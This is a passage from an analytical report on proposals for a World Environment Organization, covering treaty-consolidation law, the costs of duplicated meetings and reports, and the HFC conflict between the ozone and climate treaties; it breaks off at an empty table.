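In *A World Environmental Organization?* (2000), the economists John Whalley and Ben Zissimos proposed an organization with a quite different purpose, which was to help countries pay each other to protect the environment. They thought governments had spent too long on general principles. They counted roughly 170 environmental treaties, which in their view mostly set weak standards because the treaties seldom compensated the countries that bore the costs.

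They start from what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A power station whose emissions acidify a neighbouring country's lakes has no financial reason to stop. In the 1920s Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such activity by the amount of harm it causes others. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the two sides could bargain their way to a solution, provided it was clear who had the right to do what. The lake users can pay the power station to emit less if it has the right to pollute, while the power station has to compensate them if they have a right to clean water.

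Whalley and Zissimos describe a country with rainforest and a country without any. In an invented example, with all figures in present value, the country with rainforest, Y, can earn $300 million by clearing it. Leaving the forest standing is worth $100 million to Y's own people and $500 million to people in the other country, X, who get nothing if it is cleared. Without a deal, Y clears the forest because it gains more that way. Yet the two countries together would be better off keeping it, since the standing forest is worth $600 million to them and the cleared land only $300 million.

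Y loses $200 million by keeping the forest, so it should accept any payment above that. X should be willing to pay anything below $500 million. Suppose they agree on $350 million:

| | No deal | Deal at $350 million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country Y | $300 million from clearing | $100 million + $350 million = $450 million | $150 million |
| Country X | $0 | $500 million − $350 million = $150 million | $150 million |
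| Total | $300 million | $600 million | $300 million |

Both countries gain from the deal, but they still need an organization, partly because of timing. If X pays at the start, Y can take the money and later ask for more. If X is to pay after twenty years, Y has to trust X's future government to pay. In the proposal, X would deposit the money with the WEO, whose staff would check the forest and then either release the payment to Y or return it to X. The WEO could cover its costs by charging for this service. A fee of $10 million for each side would still leave both countries $140 million better off.

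Free riding is harder to solve. If X is five countries that each value the forest at $100 million, none of them would pay even Y's minimum price alone. If all five share the $350 million, each pays $70 million and gains a net $30 million. But a country that stays out while the other four pay gains the full $100 million without paying. If two stay out, the remaining three would each have to pay about $117 million, more than the forest is worth to them, and the deal would fail.

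Whalley and Zissimos wanted the WEO to reduce this problem by putting many deals into one negotiating round, as GATT did with tariffs, and by estimating what protection was worth to each country. This would make it easier to get all the beneficiaries to negotiate, but it would not make them pay. The theoretical research the two economists reviewed suggests that voluntary coalitions tend to stay small without transfers or links to other issues. They concluded that the WEO would probably need large members such as the United States and the European Union from the start.

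Ownership is another obstacle. Some people in rich countries treat rainforests as a common asset of humanity, while the countries that contain them regard them as their own. Whalley and Zissimos took the practical view that whoever has custody of a resource should be able to bargain over it. Even so, a government might not control a forest that poor settlers depend on.

The organization was meant to grow in stages. In its simplest form, it would verify deals and hold the money for governments, companies or community groups. Later it could look for possible deals itself, help strengthen standards in existing treaties, and link environmental promises to trade concessions. Every member would have a seat on its council, but no member would have to accept any particular deal. Existing treaties could continue, and would become redundant only where a deal achieved more.

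### A new agency with binding powers

The most recent of these designs would require states to cede much more authority. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl (2021) wrote *Towards a Global Environment Agency* for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization concerned with threats to humanity. Their agency would build on UNEP, but they considered specialized-agency status insufficient. It would gradually gain the power to make binding rules by majority vote on matters that national governments cannot or will not handle.

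The agency would have five functions. It would provide knowledge through monitoring and research, act as a legislature, help countries carry out environmental law, hold states to account and settle their disputes, and revise its own methods as it learned. It would also "orchestrate" the work of other international institutions on issues that cut across them. UNEP received a similar coordinating role in 1972, but with a weaker mandate and less money.

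This is mostly a hierarchy in Biermann's classification. States would have to accept rules they had voted against. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl see climate policy as a place to try this first, and in the short term they recommend that the parties to the UN climate convention adopt rules allowing majority voting. Any wider legislative power would depend partly on whether states also reform the UN.

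### Borrowed templates

Advocates often pointed to an existing organization to show that their design could work. Of the 17 proposals that Lodefalk and Whalley listed, eight drew on GATT or the WTO, four on the ILO and three on the WHO. None used the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), although it is the closest precedent for bringing separate treaties together.

The WTO is a poor precedent for the second stage of Biermann's plan, though he relied on it. The environmental treaties have separate memberships and governing meetings, whereas the WTO began in 1995 with agreements that already belonged to GATT and new ones that the same governments had just negotiated. To join, states had to accept nearly all of these agreements. Charnovitz points out that the environmental equivalent would be to make every WEO member ratify, say, the convention on desertification. The WTO also did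 not absorb outside organizations, and when it adopted rules on intellectual property, it left WIPO in place.

WIPO did bring existing treaties together. States founded it in 1967, and by the time Charnovitz wrote, it oversaw 21 treaties. Each kept its own parties, while WIPO provided common services and encouraged new negotiations. A WEO could bring environmental treaties together in the same way, though over a far wider range of subjects. WIPO's record shows that this may change little. Its members did not have to join the treaties, it had no system for reviewing whether members carried them out, and governments that wanted stronger rules negotiated them through GATT instead.

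The ILO is somewhere between the two. Unlike WIPO, it reviews compliance with all its conventions, and it also provides technical help and handles disputes. In 1998 it adopted a declaration of basic labour rights that covers every member, including those that have not ratified the relevant conventions. A WEO could issue a similar statement of environmental principles without changing any treaty. But states wrote the labour conventions inside the ILO, so it never had to persuade independent COPs to join. The ILO is therefore a better guide to making future environmental treaties than to merging the existing ones.

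### Which designs would have merged the treaties

Few of these designs call for an outright merger. The clearest proposal for one came in 2001 from a UN panel on development finance, chaired by former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo. The panel recommended consolidating the various environmental organizations into one but said little about how this would work.

| Design | Plan for UNEP and the treaties | Merger or upgrade? |
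|---|---|---|
| Kennan's agency (1970) | Review the work of existing bodies without absorbing them; UNEP did not yet exist | Neither |
| Palmer's organization (1992) | Make environmental law in a new specialized agency and remove overlaps between agencies | New agency, with some consolidation |
| Esty's organization (1994) | Create a strong central body on the pattern of GATT | New central body |
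| Chirac's World Authority (1998) | Bring the secretariats together under UNEP, then add a general convention | Gradual merger |
| Brokerage organization (2000) | Arrange payments between countries and leave the treaties in place | Neither |
| Biermann's two-stage plan (2001) | Make UNEP a full organization and integrate the treaties later | Upgrade first, merger later |
| Zedillo panel's organization (2001) | Consolidate the bodies that share responsibility for the environment | Merger |
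| Open-door organization (2002) | Build on UNEP and let each treaty choose whether to join | Upgrade, with optional merger |
| UNEO (2000s) | Turn UNEP into a specialized agency and leave the COPs in control | Upgrade only |
| Global Environment Agency (2021) | Build on UNEP and add binding powers over states | More than an upgrade, without an immediate merger |

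## How separate treaties could legally be brought under one organization

No UN body can merge environmental treaties by its own decision, because each treaty is a separate agreement among the states that ratified it. The General Assembly created UNEP and could abolish it, but it cannot rewrite the Basel Convention, to which it is not a party. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the general rules. Parties can amend their treaty by agreement, and a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to them. Unless a treaty has its own rule on termination, ending it normally takes the consent of every party.

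The Institut de Droit International (2023), an association of international lawyers, calls the conference of the parties (COP) the supreme organ of its treaty. The COP's powers come from the treaty's text, though some may be implied. A COP can therefore reorganize much of the treaty's administration, but it can't give away a power that the treaty reserves to it.

*International Environmental Governance* (Fauchald 2010), a legal study that the Fridtjof Nansen Institute prepared for Norway's environment ministry, worked out what this allows for 15 global treaties linked to UNEP. It compared three reforms: a stronger UNEP with its existing mandate and closer cooperation among groups of treaties; a UNEP with new powers and a High Commissioner for the Environment; and a WEO set up as a specialized agency. It covered only the law, not whether governments would agree or whether the environment would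 benefit. It also assumed that the existing treaties would continue, so a full merger goes further than any of the three reforms.

The General Assembly could, without the COPs' permission, ask UNEP to assess how most of the treaties were working and send the COPs recommendations. It could also have UNEP review each country's environmental record periodically, as the UN already does for human rights, provided the reviews did not address specific treaty provisions. But Fauchald concluded that giving UNEP's governing body power to make decisions for a treaty would require amending that treaty.

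There are four main routes to consolidation, listed here from the easiest to the hardest:

| Route | Who decides | Majority | Ratification | Countries' environmental duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared services | Each COP, or the secretariats in minor matters | The COP's ordinary rule | No | Unchanged |
| New host for a secretariat | Each COP | Usually the ordinary rule, sometimes higher | No, with one or two exceptions | Unchanged |
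| Amendment of each treaty | Each COP, then each government | From two-thirds to consensus | Yes | Unchanged if the amendment covers only institutions |
| New founding treaty | A conference of states, then each government | Normally two-thirds to adopt the text | Yes | Unchanged if the old treaties stay in force; replaced among ratifying states if it absorbs them |

### Shared services

Two treaties can share a legal office through an agreement that their secretariats draft and each treaty's conference of the parties (COP) votes on separately. The chemicals treaties used parallel decisions of this kind to join their secretariats. Fauchald found that none of the 15 treaties would need amending for joint legal, financial or computing services. Secretariats can often sign such agreements themselves, but they should get their COP's backing if the costs will continue beyond its next meeting.

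Voting rules vary between treaties. Under the Basel Convention's rules of procedure, as SPREP explains, the COP tries for consensus and, if that fails, can decide most matters by a two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting. In 2010 the parties to at least five of the 15 treaties, including those on climate and biodiversity, still disagreed about how to make decisions when consensus failed. Under those treaties, a few governments might hold up even a shared office.

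A COP has less freedom to share committees with other treaties than to share accountants. It can merge a scientific committee it created with another treaty's, but if the treaty itself created the committee, a formal merger requires an amendment. Sharing a compliance body is harder still, because nine of the 15 treaties already had their own bodies for judging whether states complied, or provisions requiring them, so a common UNEP body could not take over that work. The COPs of five others could choose to use a common body without amending their treaties. The remaining treaty, the World Heritage Convention, is tied so closely to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, that Fauchald thought an amendment would be the best way to include it.

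COPs can also meet in the same city at the same time, again with the exception of World Heritage, whose members must meet during UNESCO's general conference. But a single COP for several treaties would let states influence treaties they had never joined. In 2010 the Basel Convention had 174 parties, the Stockholm Convention 172 and the Rotterdam Convention 139. Fauchald thought a joint COP would cause significant legal problems even for these three, which are unusually similar.

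If a COP declines to share a service, its treaty keeps the existing arrangement. A government that votes against sharing and loses has to accept the shared office, but its duties on waste or chemicals don't change.

### A new host for the secretariat

Most conferences of the parties (COPs) can move their treaty's secretariat to another organization by an ordinary decision, which governments do not need to ratify. None of the 15 treaties specifies the city where the staff must work. In 2010, UNEP already hosted nine of the treaties' secretariats.

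Two treaties have stricter rules for moving their secretariats. The Ramsar Convention on wetlands has its secretariat at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, a body that includes both governments and private groups. Moving it requires the votes of two-thirds of all parties, including those absent from the meeting. With 160 parties in 2010, that meant 107 votes, so if only 120 countries had attended, all but 13 would have had to agree. The Rotterdam Convention, whose secretariat UNEP shares with the FAO, requires the votes of three-quarters of the parties present and voting, and its COP must also find that the secretariat is not working as intended.

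Moving the World Heritage secretariat would require a treaty amendment, and moving the secretariat of the FAO's treaty on plant genetic resources arguably would too. Replacing UNEP with a WEO might also require amendments to other treaties. The convention on trade in endangered species (CITES), for example, names UNEP as the provider of its secretariat. The WEO's founding treaty could reduce this problem by making the WEO UNEP's legal successor, but some parties might still want the text changed.

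The parties' preferences are often a bigger obstacle than the law. Governments turned down UNEP's offer to host the desertification convention's secretariat. A proposal to move Ramsar's secretariat to UNEP had also failed to win enough support by 2010.

Parties that vote against moving a treaty's secretariat to a new host stay in the treaty and deal with that host. If the host is a World Environment Organization they have not joined, they will depend on the staff of an organization in which they have no vote. Their commitments remain the same, and they can still vote in the treaty's conference of the parties, which continues to set the secretariat's work.

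### Amending each treaty

Governments would have to amend the treaties to let a WEO give COPs binding orders or to replace several COPs with one. Even some clerical changes would require amendments. Each treaty names a depositary, the government or international official who keeps the original text and receives the ratifications. None of the 15 names UNEP's Executive Director, and Fauchald found that transferring the role to a WEO would mean amending all of them.

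According to the Basel Convention's *Amendments* page, only a party can propose an amendment, so neither UNEP nor a new WEO could do so. The secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the COP meets. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt the proposal by a three-quarters majority. Other treaties' requirements range from a two-thirds majority to full consensus.

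Ratification is slower. The Basel amendment on exports from industrialized countries dates from 22 September 1995, according to the certified text in the UK Government's *Amendment to the Basel Convention* (2024), and it took more than 24 years to come into force. That amendment was a disputed change to trade rules, and a purely administrative one might go faster. But bringing all 15 treaties under a WEO's authority would need 15 such processes, each with its own parties and required majority.

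A party that rejects an amendment remains bound by the original treaty in its relations with all other parties, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A state that joins after the amendment takes effect is normally bound by the amended treaty in its relations with parties that ratified the amendment, and by the original treaty in its relations with those that did not.

This is awkward but workable for a rule on exports, because an exporter can follow different rules for different destinations. It is much less workable for a change in who runs the treaty, because a COP can't take orders from a WEO on behalf of 100 parties while remaining independent on behalf of the other 70. The 100 also couldn't make a side agreement to put the COP under the WEO, since under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* some parties can't change a treaty between themselves in a way that affects the others'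 rights. An institutional amendment would therefore need almost every party's ratification before anyone could safely use it.

An amendment that changed only a treaty's institutions would not affect countries' commitments on wetlands or waste. But parties that disliked those commitments could use the negotiation to propose other changes.

### A new founding treaty

The General Assembly could start negotiations on a founding treaty for a WEO if ECOSOC or UNEP's governing body recommended it. Under general treaty law, an international conference adopts a text by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Only states that then ratify the treaty become members.

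Fauchald expected membership to grow slowly, which would be a problem for an organization meant to serve treaties that nearly every country had joined, such as the ozone agreements with 196 parties. The study therefore assumed a short founding treaty that set up institutions and procedures but contained few environmental rules.

Governments could bring the existing treaties under a WEO by listing them in an annex to its founding treaty, much as the WTO does with trade agreements. Each COP could instead sign an agreement with the WEO, as in Charnovitz's open-door plan. A looser version would leave the treaties outside the WEO but have it provide services and act as depositary. Making it the depositary would require amending the treaties.

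An annex could create unexpected work if, for example, the WEO required treaties to use all six official UN languages. CITES would then have to add Arabic, and the Ramsar Convention Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Separate agreements could allow exceptions. Either way, the WEO could monitor the treaties and advise their COPs, though the COPs might first have to change their rules of procedure.

A COP might even promise, in a separate agreement, to follow the WEO's instructions. Fauchald thought the legal difficulties "may not be fundamental", because the instructions could not change countries' rights and duties. The political difficulty is easier to see, since a WEO with 120 members might be instructing a COP with 190 parties, 70 of which had no vote in the WEO.

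All of these arrangements leave the old treaties and their commitments in force. A founding treaty that absorbed the old treaties would have to restate or replace those commitments, so it is the only route that necessarily reopens them. It is also the hardest to complete, because an old treaty ends automatically only if all its parties join the new one and intend it to take over, or if the two are too incompatible to apply together.

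### When only some states ratify

Suppose governments write a new treaty to replace two older ones, the first with 190 parties and the second with 165, all of which also belong to the first. If 120 of those 165 states ratify the new treaty, the other 45 remain in both old treaties, and 25 states remain in only the first.

The 190 states form 17,955 possible pairs, and the rules between two states depend on which treaties they share:

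| The two states | Number of pairs | Rules between them |
|---|---|---|
| Both have ratified the new treaty | 7,140 | The new treaty, plus any old rules compatible with it |
| Both belong to the two old treaties, but at least one has not ratified the new one | 6,390 | Both old treaties |
| At least one belongs only to the larger old treaty | 4,425 | The larger old treaty |

Although 63 per cent of the states have ratified the new treaty, it governs only 40 per cent of the pairs of states. If it requires 30 days' notice for a waste shipment and the old one requires 60, an exporter has to check which treaties the importing country has joined. Some duties can't vary by partner country. If an old treaty bans production of a chemical and the new one allows it, a state in both would break its promise to the 70 states outside the new treaty by starting production.

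The merger also increases the number of institutions for a while. The two old COPs have to keep meeting because their treaties still have parties, and the new organization adds its own assembly. The 120 states belong to all three bodies and may have to pay for them all.

The 120 states could avoid this by withdrawing from the old treaties, where the rules allow it. But the old treaties would not end just because their membership fell. One would continue with 70 parties and the other with 45, and none of the three treaties would include both the 120 states that left and the 70 that stayed. As a result, 8,400 pairs of states, almost half the total, would lose the common rules they had.

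A treaty comes into force on whatever terms its text sets, so negotiators could avoid the overlap by having the new treaty take effect only once every party to the old ones had ratified it. But any one of the 190 states in this example could then block the merger by not ratifying.

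## What duplication between treaties costs, and how much a merger would save

A merger that takes years to ratify is worthwhile only if it saves governments a good deal. Separate treaties burden them mainly with days of meetings, travel, national reports, secretariats that do similar jobs, and demands on the time of the few officials who know the subject. Lawyers call this "treaty congestion", when states have accepted more treaties than their ministries can comfortably manage. A merger would reduce some of these burdens much more than others.

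### Meetings and decisions

The best-known measurement is now 17 years old. Muñoz, Thrasher and Najam (2009), in *Measuring the Negotiation Burden of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, counted the meeting days, decisions and secretariat budgets of ten leading agreements from 1992 to 2007, including only the most important meetings. The load grew after 1992, then levelled off at about 115 meeting days and 185 decisions a year. The ten treaties met for 1,626 days over the period, according to the Pardee Center's *Pardee Researchers Publish Paper in Global Environmental Politics*, which averages 102 days a year.

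The combined budget of the ten treaty secretariats rose from $8.18 million in 1992 to $75.83 million in 2007. Some of the increase probably reflects new treaties, since the conventions on climate, biodiversity and desertification all came out of the 1992 Rio summit.

These figures measure the treaties' workload, not how much of it was duplicated. A 12-day meeting on wildlife trade and a 12-day meeting on hazardous waste may have little in common beyond opening speeches and a budget debate. The study also left out smaller meetings, so the full workload was more than 115 days.

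In 2026, a government that belonged to all three Rio conventions had to staff nearly six weeks of negotiations, in three countries, within 14 weeks. The desertification convention scheduled its COP in Ulaanbaatar for 17 to 28 August, according to Nia Tero's *Despite Improved Recognition of Indigenous Peoples, Fragmented Rio Conventions Limit Indigenous Influence* (2026). The two-week biodiversity COP opened in Yerevan on 19 October, and the climate COP in Antalya, also two weeks long, ended on 22 November.

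### National reports

Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, told the General Assembly in June 2026 that an inventory had found more than 40 environmental reporting mechanisms covering climate, nature and pollution. He called them burdensome and said some could be simplified or even combined. His remarks come from a machine-made UN transcript that garbles several names.

The forty mechanisms don't necessarily require forty reports a year from every country, and Stiell did not say how many apply to a typical government or how long each one takes. The inventory therefore can't be converted into hours or money, but it does support the complaint that the system is complicated. IPS Noticias reported from the Samarkand meeting that countries short of staff find the requirements increasingly hard to meet. The head of the chemicals treaties' secretariat said there that the people who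 hold the data do not always share it.

A combined form would save officials from entering the same laws, contact details and trade figures several times, but they would still have to collect the data. A government reporting its hazardous waste exports, for example, would need to get the figures from ports and companies, whichever organization received the form.

### A small ministry and a large one

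The burden depends heavily on how many people a government can spare. The example below compares a small ministry that has three officials for the ten treaties with a large one that has 60. It uses the 115 meeting days that Muñoz and colleagues measured, and all the other figures are invented. Each official works 220 days a year. Both ministries file ten reports a year, each taking 15 working days, and every meeting splits into four groups that negotiate at the same time.

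| | Small ministry | Large ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Officials for the ten treaties | 3 | 60 |
| Delegates at each meeting | 1 | 8 |
| Working days spent in meetings | 115 | 920 |
| Working days spent on reports | 150 | 150 |
| Share of staff time on both | 40% | 8% |
| Negotiating groups covered at once | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4, with two people each |

The large ministry spends four times as many days on this work, but the small one uses five times the share of its staff time and still misses most of the negotiation. Reports account for much of the difference in share because the work they require varies little with a country's size. A large economy may have more waste or emissions to count, but a small island state has to understand the same questions and fill in the same form.

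Small states complain about this, but not all of them conclude that treaties should merge. At the June briefing, the Solomon Islands, speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum, said that simpler administration would help small countries that deal with many UN bodies. Palau, speaking for the Alliance of Small Island States, agreed that closer cooperation among treaties could reduce the burden, but said that the main difficulty for these states was a lack of finance, technology and technical support.

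Duplication also affects people outside government delegations. Nia Tero, a non-profit that works with Indigenous peoples, drew on two years of discussions with their representatives and found that the separation of the three Rio conventions made it harder for them to take part. They see climate, biodiversity and land as one subject but have to follow it through three sets of negotiations.

### A ceiling on administrative savings

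Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management, gave the General Assembly a figure that helps to limit the claims about administration. "Enabling functions", the administrative and operational work behind UN programmes, make up 12 per cent of the UN system's spending, according to the same machine-made United Nations transcript. If a reorganization cut those costs by a quarter, it would free 3 per cent of total spending:

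25% × 12% = 3%

Even if administration cost nothing, the saving could not exceed 12 per cent, a limit that comes from arithmetic rather than a UN forecast. Pollard herself said that efficiency gains would not make up for the fall in income, which the UN expected to be 21 per cent between 2024 and 2027.

The 12 per cent figure may be too low for treaties. The UN system includes agencies that spend billions on food and medicine, while a treaty secretariat mainly pays people to organize meetings and prepare documents. The next table therefore also includes higher shares, all applied to the ten secretariats' combined 2007 budget of $75.83 million.

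| Administration as a share of the budget | Saving if a merger cuts it by 25% | Saving if a merger cuts it by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | $2.3 million | $4.5 million |
| 30% | $5.7 million | $11.4 million |
| 50% | $9.5 million | $19.0 million |

The largest figure, $19 million, assumes that half of each budget goes on administration and that a merger eliminates half of that. It is still less than 0.5 per cent of the $4.0 billion in multilateral environmental funding that Inomata and Cazeau reported for 2012. The comparison is rough because the years differ, but the treaties' office costs are a small part of environmental spending.

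Most of this money would go back to the largest contributors. If the merger saved $2.3 million a year and the parties shared it in proportion to their dues, a country that paid 20 per cent of the budget would get back about $460,000 a year. One that paid 0.01 per cent would get about $230, less than the price of a flight to most COPs. A small state has much more to gain from fewer trips and simpler reports than from a cheaper secretariat.

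Other UN bodies have also saved money by pooling services without merging. The acting head of the World Food Programme told the June briefing that a service 22 agencies used to book vehicles, travel and the like produced more than $18 million in efficiencies in 2025. Another speaker said the paperwork for hiring a contractor could cost up to 80 per cent less through a shared provider than in-house, but that is the upper limit for one kind of transaction and can't be applied to a whole budget. The UNSDG, the group of UN bodies that work on development, aims for $554 million in annual efficiency gains by 2028, partly through more shared offices and services.

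Treaties could join such arrangements while keeping their own COPs. A fair estimate of a merger's savings would therefore exclude whatever pooling could save, and would be lower than the figures in the table.

### The cost of changing over

Reorganizations cost money before they save any. Staff have to move, accounts and computer systems must be merged, and governments need extra meetings to agree on the details. If the changeover cost a hypothetical $10 million, a saving of $2.3 million a year would take more than four years to repay it. Repayment would take longer if some states didn't ratify and the old COPs had to continue for them.

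It is harder to put a monetary value on lost expertise. MOPAN's *Multilateral effectiveness in a shifting landscape* warns that short-term savings often hide such risks. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organizations, found that most UN bodies plan their future staffing poorly. Large cuts or relocations could therefore remove people who handle oversight or technical advice before anyone is ready to replace them. A treaty secretariat, for example, might lose the only person who remembers why the parties worded a waste category as they did.

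Sharing an office can also create new work. The UN human rights office, which used the UN Development Programme's services, told MOPAN that it had limited control over purchasing and could not see its spending in real time. Differences between the two bodies' rules also created financial risk. The human rights office is now trying to bring these functions back in-house. MOPAN concluded that the gains from administrative reform are "real but uneven", and that the hidden drawbacks include weaker quality control and lost knowledge.

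*Lessons Learned from the BRS Conventions Synergies Process* (Boljkovac, Schally and Dodds, 2026) reports that the chemicals treaties avoided some of this by sharing existing posts instead of making large staff cuts, and that donors funded much of the transition. It favours extending the approach.

### Fewer meetings or longer ones

A merger would reduce travel more reliably than it would reduce negotiation. If one joint COP replaced ten COPs in different cities, delegates would make one trip instead of ten, but they would still have to discuss wetlands, waste and the climate.

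Suppose the 115 meeting days are split evenly among the ten treaties, and each treaty spends two of its 11.5 days on speeches, elections, budgets and other routine business. If one joint meeting handled all the routine business in two days, it would save 18 days but leave 95 days of negotiation. A 97-day conference would be impractical, so the organizers might run five sets of talks at the same time and finish in 21 days.

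If a joint meeting ran five sets of talks in parallel, a delegation of 30 people could easily cover them all. An official travelling alone could follow only one at a time, or a fifth of the substance, whereas ten separate meetings would have let that official attend each in turn. A small ministry would therefore save on travel and hotels but lose influence unless it sent more people. The joint meeting could run fewer sessions in parallel, but it would then last longer.

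A single treaty's agenda can also grow too long for the time available. The biodiversity COP in Cali ran out of time and governments needed another round in Rome, according to the Guardian, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Biodiversity Summit Begins*. Climate talks began with cutting emissions and now also cover adaptation, technology and the side effects of climate policy. Governments added these subjects without creating a new treaty organization for each, and a merger would not shorten the agenda.

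A merger also wouldn't make governments agree. Down To Earth's *After COP31 failure, UN climate chief calls for overhaul of climate diplomacy* reported that the 2026 climate COP ended without an overarching decision because of disputes over fossil fuels, finance and the 1.5°C warming limit. Stiell, the UN climate chief, responded by proposing, among other things, that the climate process work with governments all year round. That could produce better decisions, but it would give small ministries more to do.

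A simpler way to reduce meetings is to hold them less often. In the foreword to a review of 2025 by IISD (2026), the head of the chemicals secretariat wrote that a two-year gap between COPs left time to carry out their decisions. Moving an annual COP to every second year would halve its meeting days without a merger, if the sessions stayed the same length. But a government with an urgent proposal might have to wait two years for a decision.

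### Costs that come with the commitments

For each kind of cost, only part comes from having separate institutions.

| Cost | What a merger could cut | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting days | Repeated speeches, elections and budget debates | Negotiation over each problem |
| Travel | Separate trips to separate COPs | Longer stays or larger delegations |
| National reports | Repeated questions and incompatible formats | Collecting and checking the data |
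| Secretariats | Duplicate managers, lawyers, accountants and computer systems | Specialists in each subject |
| Scarce negotiators | Time spent travelling and learning different procedures | The need to understand each subject |

Duplicate reporting looks like the best place for small states to save time, because answering the same questions repeatedly adds no information. Reducing it doesn't require a merger. The UN80 reviewers recommended harmonized reporting as a separate measure from consolidation, according to the briefing slides in Dodds (2026), *UN 80 Initiative. Work Package # 27. Environment*. Governments could save still more by abolishing some reports, but they would then know less about whether other countries were keeping their promises.

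Carrying out the treaties' commitments costs far more than running their institutions. Stiell put the projected finance for all the environmental agreements at $5 trillion to $7 trillion a year. Even the lower figure is more than 60,000 times the combined budget of the ten secretariats in 2007. A country that has promised to clean up a contaminated site or protect a forest would still have to pay for it after a merger.

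## Whether one organization would settle conflicts between treaties

Shared forms and fewer trips would save officials time but would not help when one treaty's rules undermine another treaty. The clearest example concerns the gases in refrigerators and air conditioners.

### The gas that replaced CFCs

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit and later phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so do not damage the ozone layer. But HFCs trap a great deal of heat. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a, long the standard coolant in cars, warms the climate as much as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the values the protocol uses.

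The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, required industrialized countries to limit a group of gases that included HFCs. Meanwhile, the Montreal Protocol's fund was paying developing countries to replace older chemicals, often with HFCs. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, which draws lessons for AI from older international regimes, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) treat HFCs as one of the most notable cases of contradictory environmental policy. They blame the lack of a central authority, since nothing obliges treaty bodies to defer to UNEP when their work overlaps.

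In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. India and several Gulf states objected that a gas that only warms the climate belonged under the climate treaties. The choice mattered because the Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries, while the Montreal Protocol did but also had a fund to help pay for the change.

The parties reached a deal in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. (Cihon and colleagues date it to 2015.) The Kigali Amendment gave different groups of countries different timetables, with cuts measured against a baseline for each country:

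| Group | First limit | Last limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most industrialized countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut in 2047 |

The limits apply to the warming effect of the gases rather than their weight, so a country can comply by using less gas or by switching to one that causes less warming. For example, replacing 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a with the same weight of HFC-32, which has a global warming potential of 675, cuts the total by 53 per cent, from 1.43 million to 675,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

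Governments did this without merging anything. The amendment states that it does not exempt HFCs from the climate treaties, so a country may have to limit its production and use of HFCs under one treaty and report its emissions of them under another.

The nineteen-year delay between Kyoto and Kigali is harder to defend, because companies built factories and equipment around HFCs in that time. A WEO might have spotted the conflict earlier and asked the ozone fund to consider how replacements would affect the climate before paying for them. But the same governments would have sat in its assembly, and India would still have wanted more time and money.

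### The case for a central authority

Advocates of a WEO see the conflict over HFCs as a symptom of COPs making rules in isolation. Nyekwere compares the present system to a country that abolishes its environment ministry and divides the work among the ministries for farming, industry, energy and trade, which few governments would choose to do. Nyekwere also thinks the treaty secretariats have grown into medium-sized bureaucracies that tend to diverge.

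A second argument is that political leaders need one place to make decisions. An official at a waste COP cannot usually trade a concession there for one on climate finance, but a head of government can. In 1997 the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, told the UN General Assembly that environmental protection needed a "clearly-audible voice" at the UN. Cihon and colleagues similarly expect a centralized institution to have more influence over both its member states and rival organizations.

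Advocates most often have the WTO in mind as the rival. In 1999 its head, Renato Ruggiero, called for a WEO as a counterweight. Nyekwere finds this surprising because officials usually prefer to expand their own organization's powers.

### Whether trade law has a "chilling" effect

The argument for a counterweight to the WTO rests partly on the claim that environmental negotiators censor themselves for fear of its rulings. Suppose a treaty forbids its members to buy a chemical from countries outside it. One of those countries could complain to the WTO that the ban breaks the rule that WTO members must treat each other equally. If it won, it might be able to restrict trade in return, and no environmental body could overturn the ruling. Negotiators who expect this may leave the ban out of the treaty. Cihon and colleagues call this a "chilling" effect and regard it as evidence of how much power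 a central body can have.

The effect is difficult to measure because there is no record of clauses that nobody proposed. It is clearly not universal. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment more than twenty years after they created the WTO, and it bans trade in HFCs with countries that have not joined it, starting in 2033. Parties to the Basel Convention also extended its trade controls to most plastic waste. The claim is more plausible for climate change, where the main treaties do not ban trade with countries outside them.

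Some governments now risk a trade dispute even over climate policy. The European Union charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them. Many developing countries complained about such unilateral measures at the 2026 climate COP, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026) in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, published by the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. A WEO could have given governments somewhere to negotiate a common rule on these charges, but it could not have overruled the WTO, whose members would still have to accept any exception to trade law.

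### What the critics object to

In *Reforming International Environmental Governance* (2004), the political scientists Sebastian Oberthür and Thomas Gehring argue that replacing the separate regimes with an organization would change little by itself, because organizations and regimes are not fundamentally different. Governments use both to make joint decisions. Their earlier German article, *Was bringt eine Weltumweltorganisation?*, argued that the major environmental regimes were already organizations in this sense.

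A WEO would therefore have to change either how governments decide or which subjects they decide together. Oberthür and Gehring consider three versions. The first brings existing regimes into one organization without changing their procedures, which they think would be largely irrelevant. The second combines the separate negotiations into large bargaining rounds, which they expect to work badly. The third lets the organization make and enforce decisions against the will of some members. That could achieve a great deal, but they see no prospect of governments agreeing to it. They conclude that a WEO cannot be realistic, significant and beneficial at once, and they would rather devote the available political effort to the separate regimes.

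The second version needs a closer look because linking subjects can help as well as hurt. In the invented example below, a rule can pass only if all three countries agree. The numbers are each country's gain or loss.

| | Climate rule | Waste rule | Ozone rule | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
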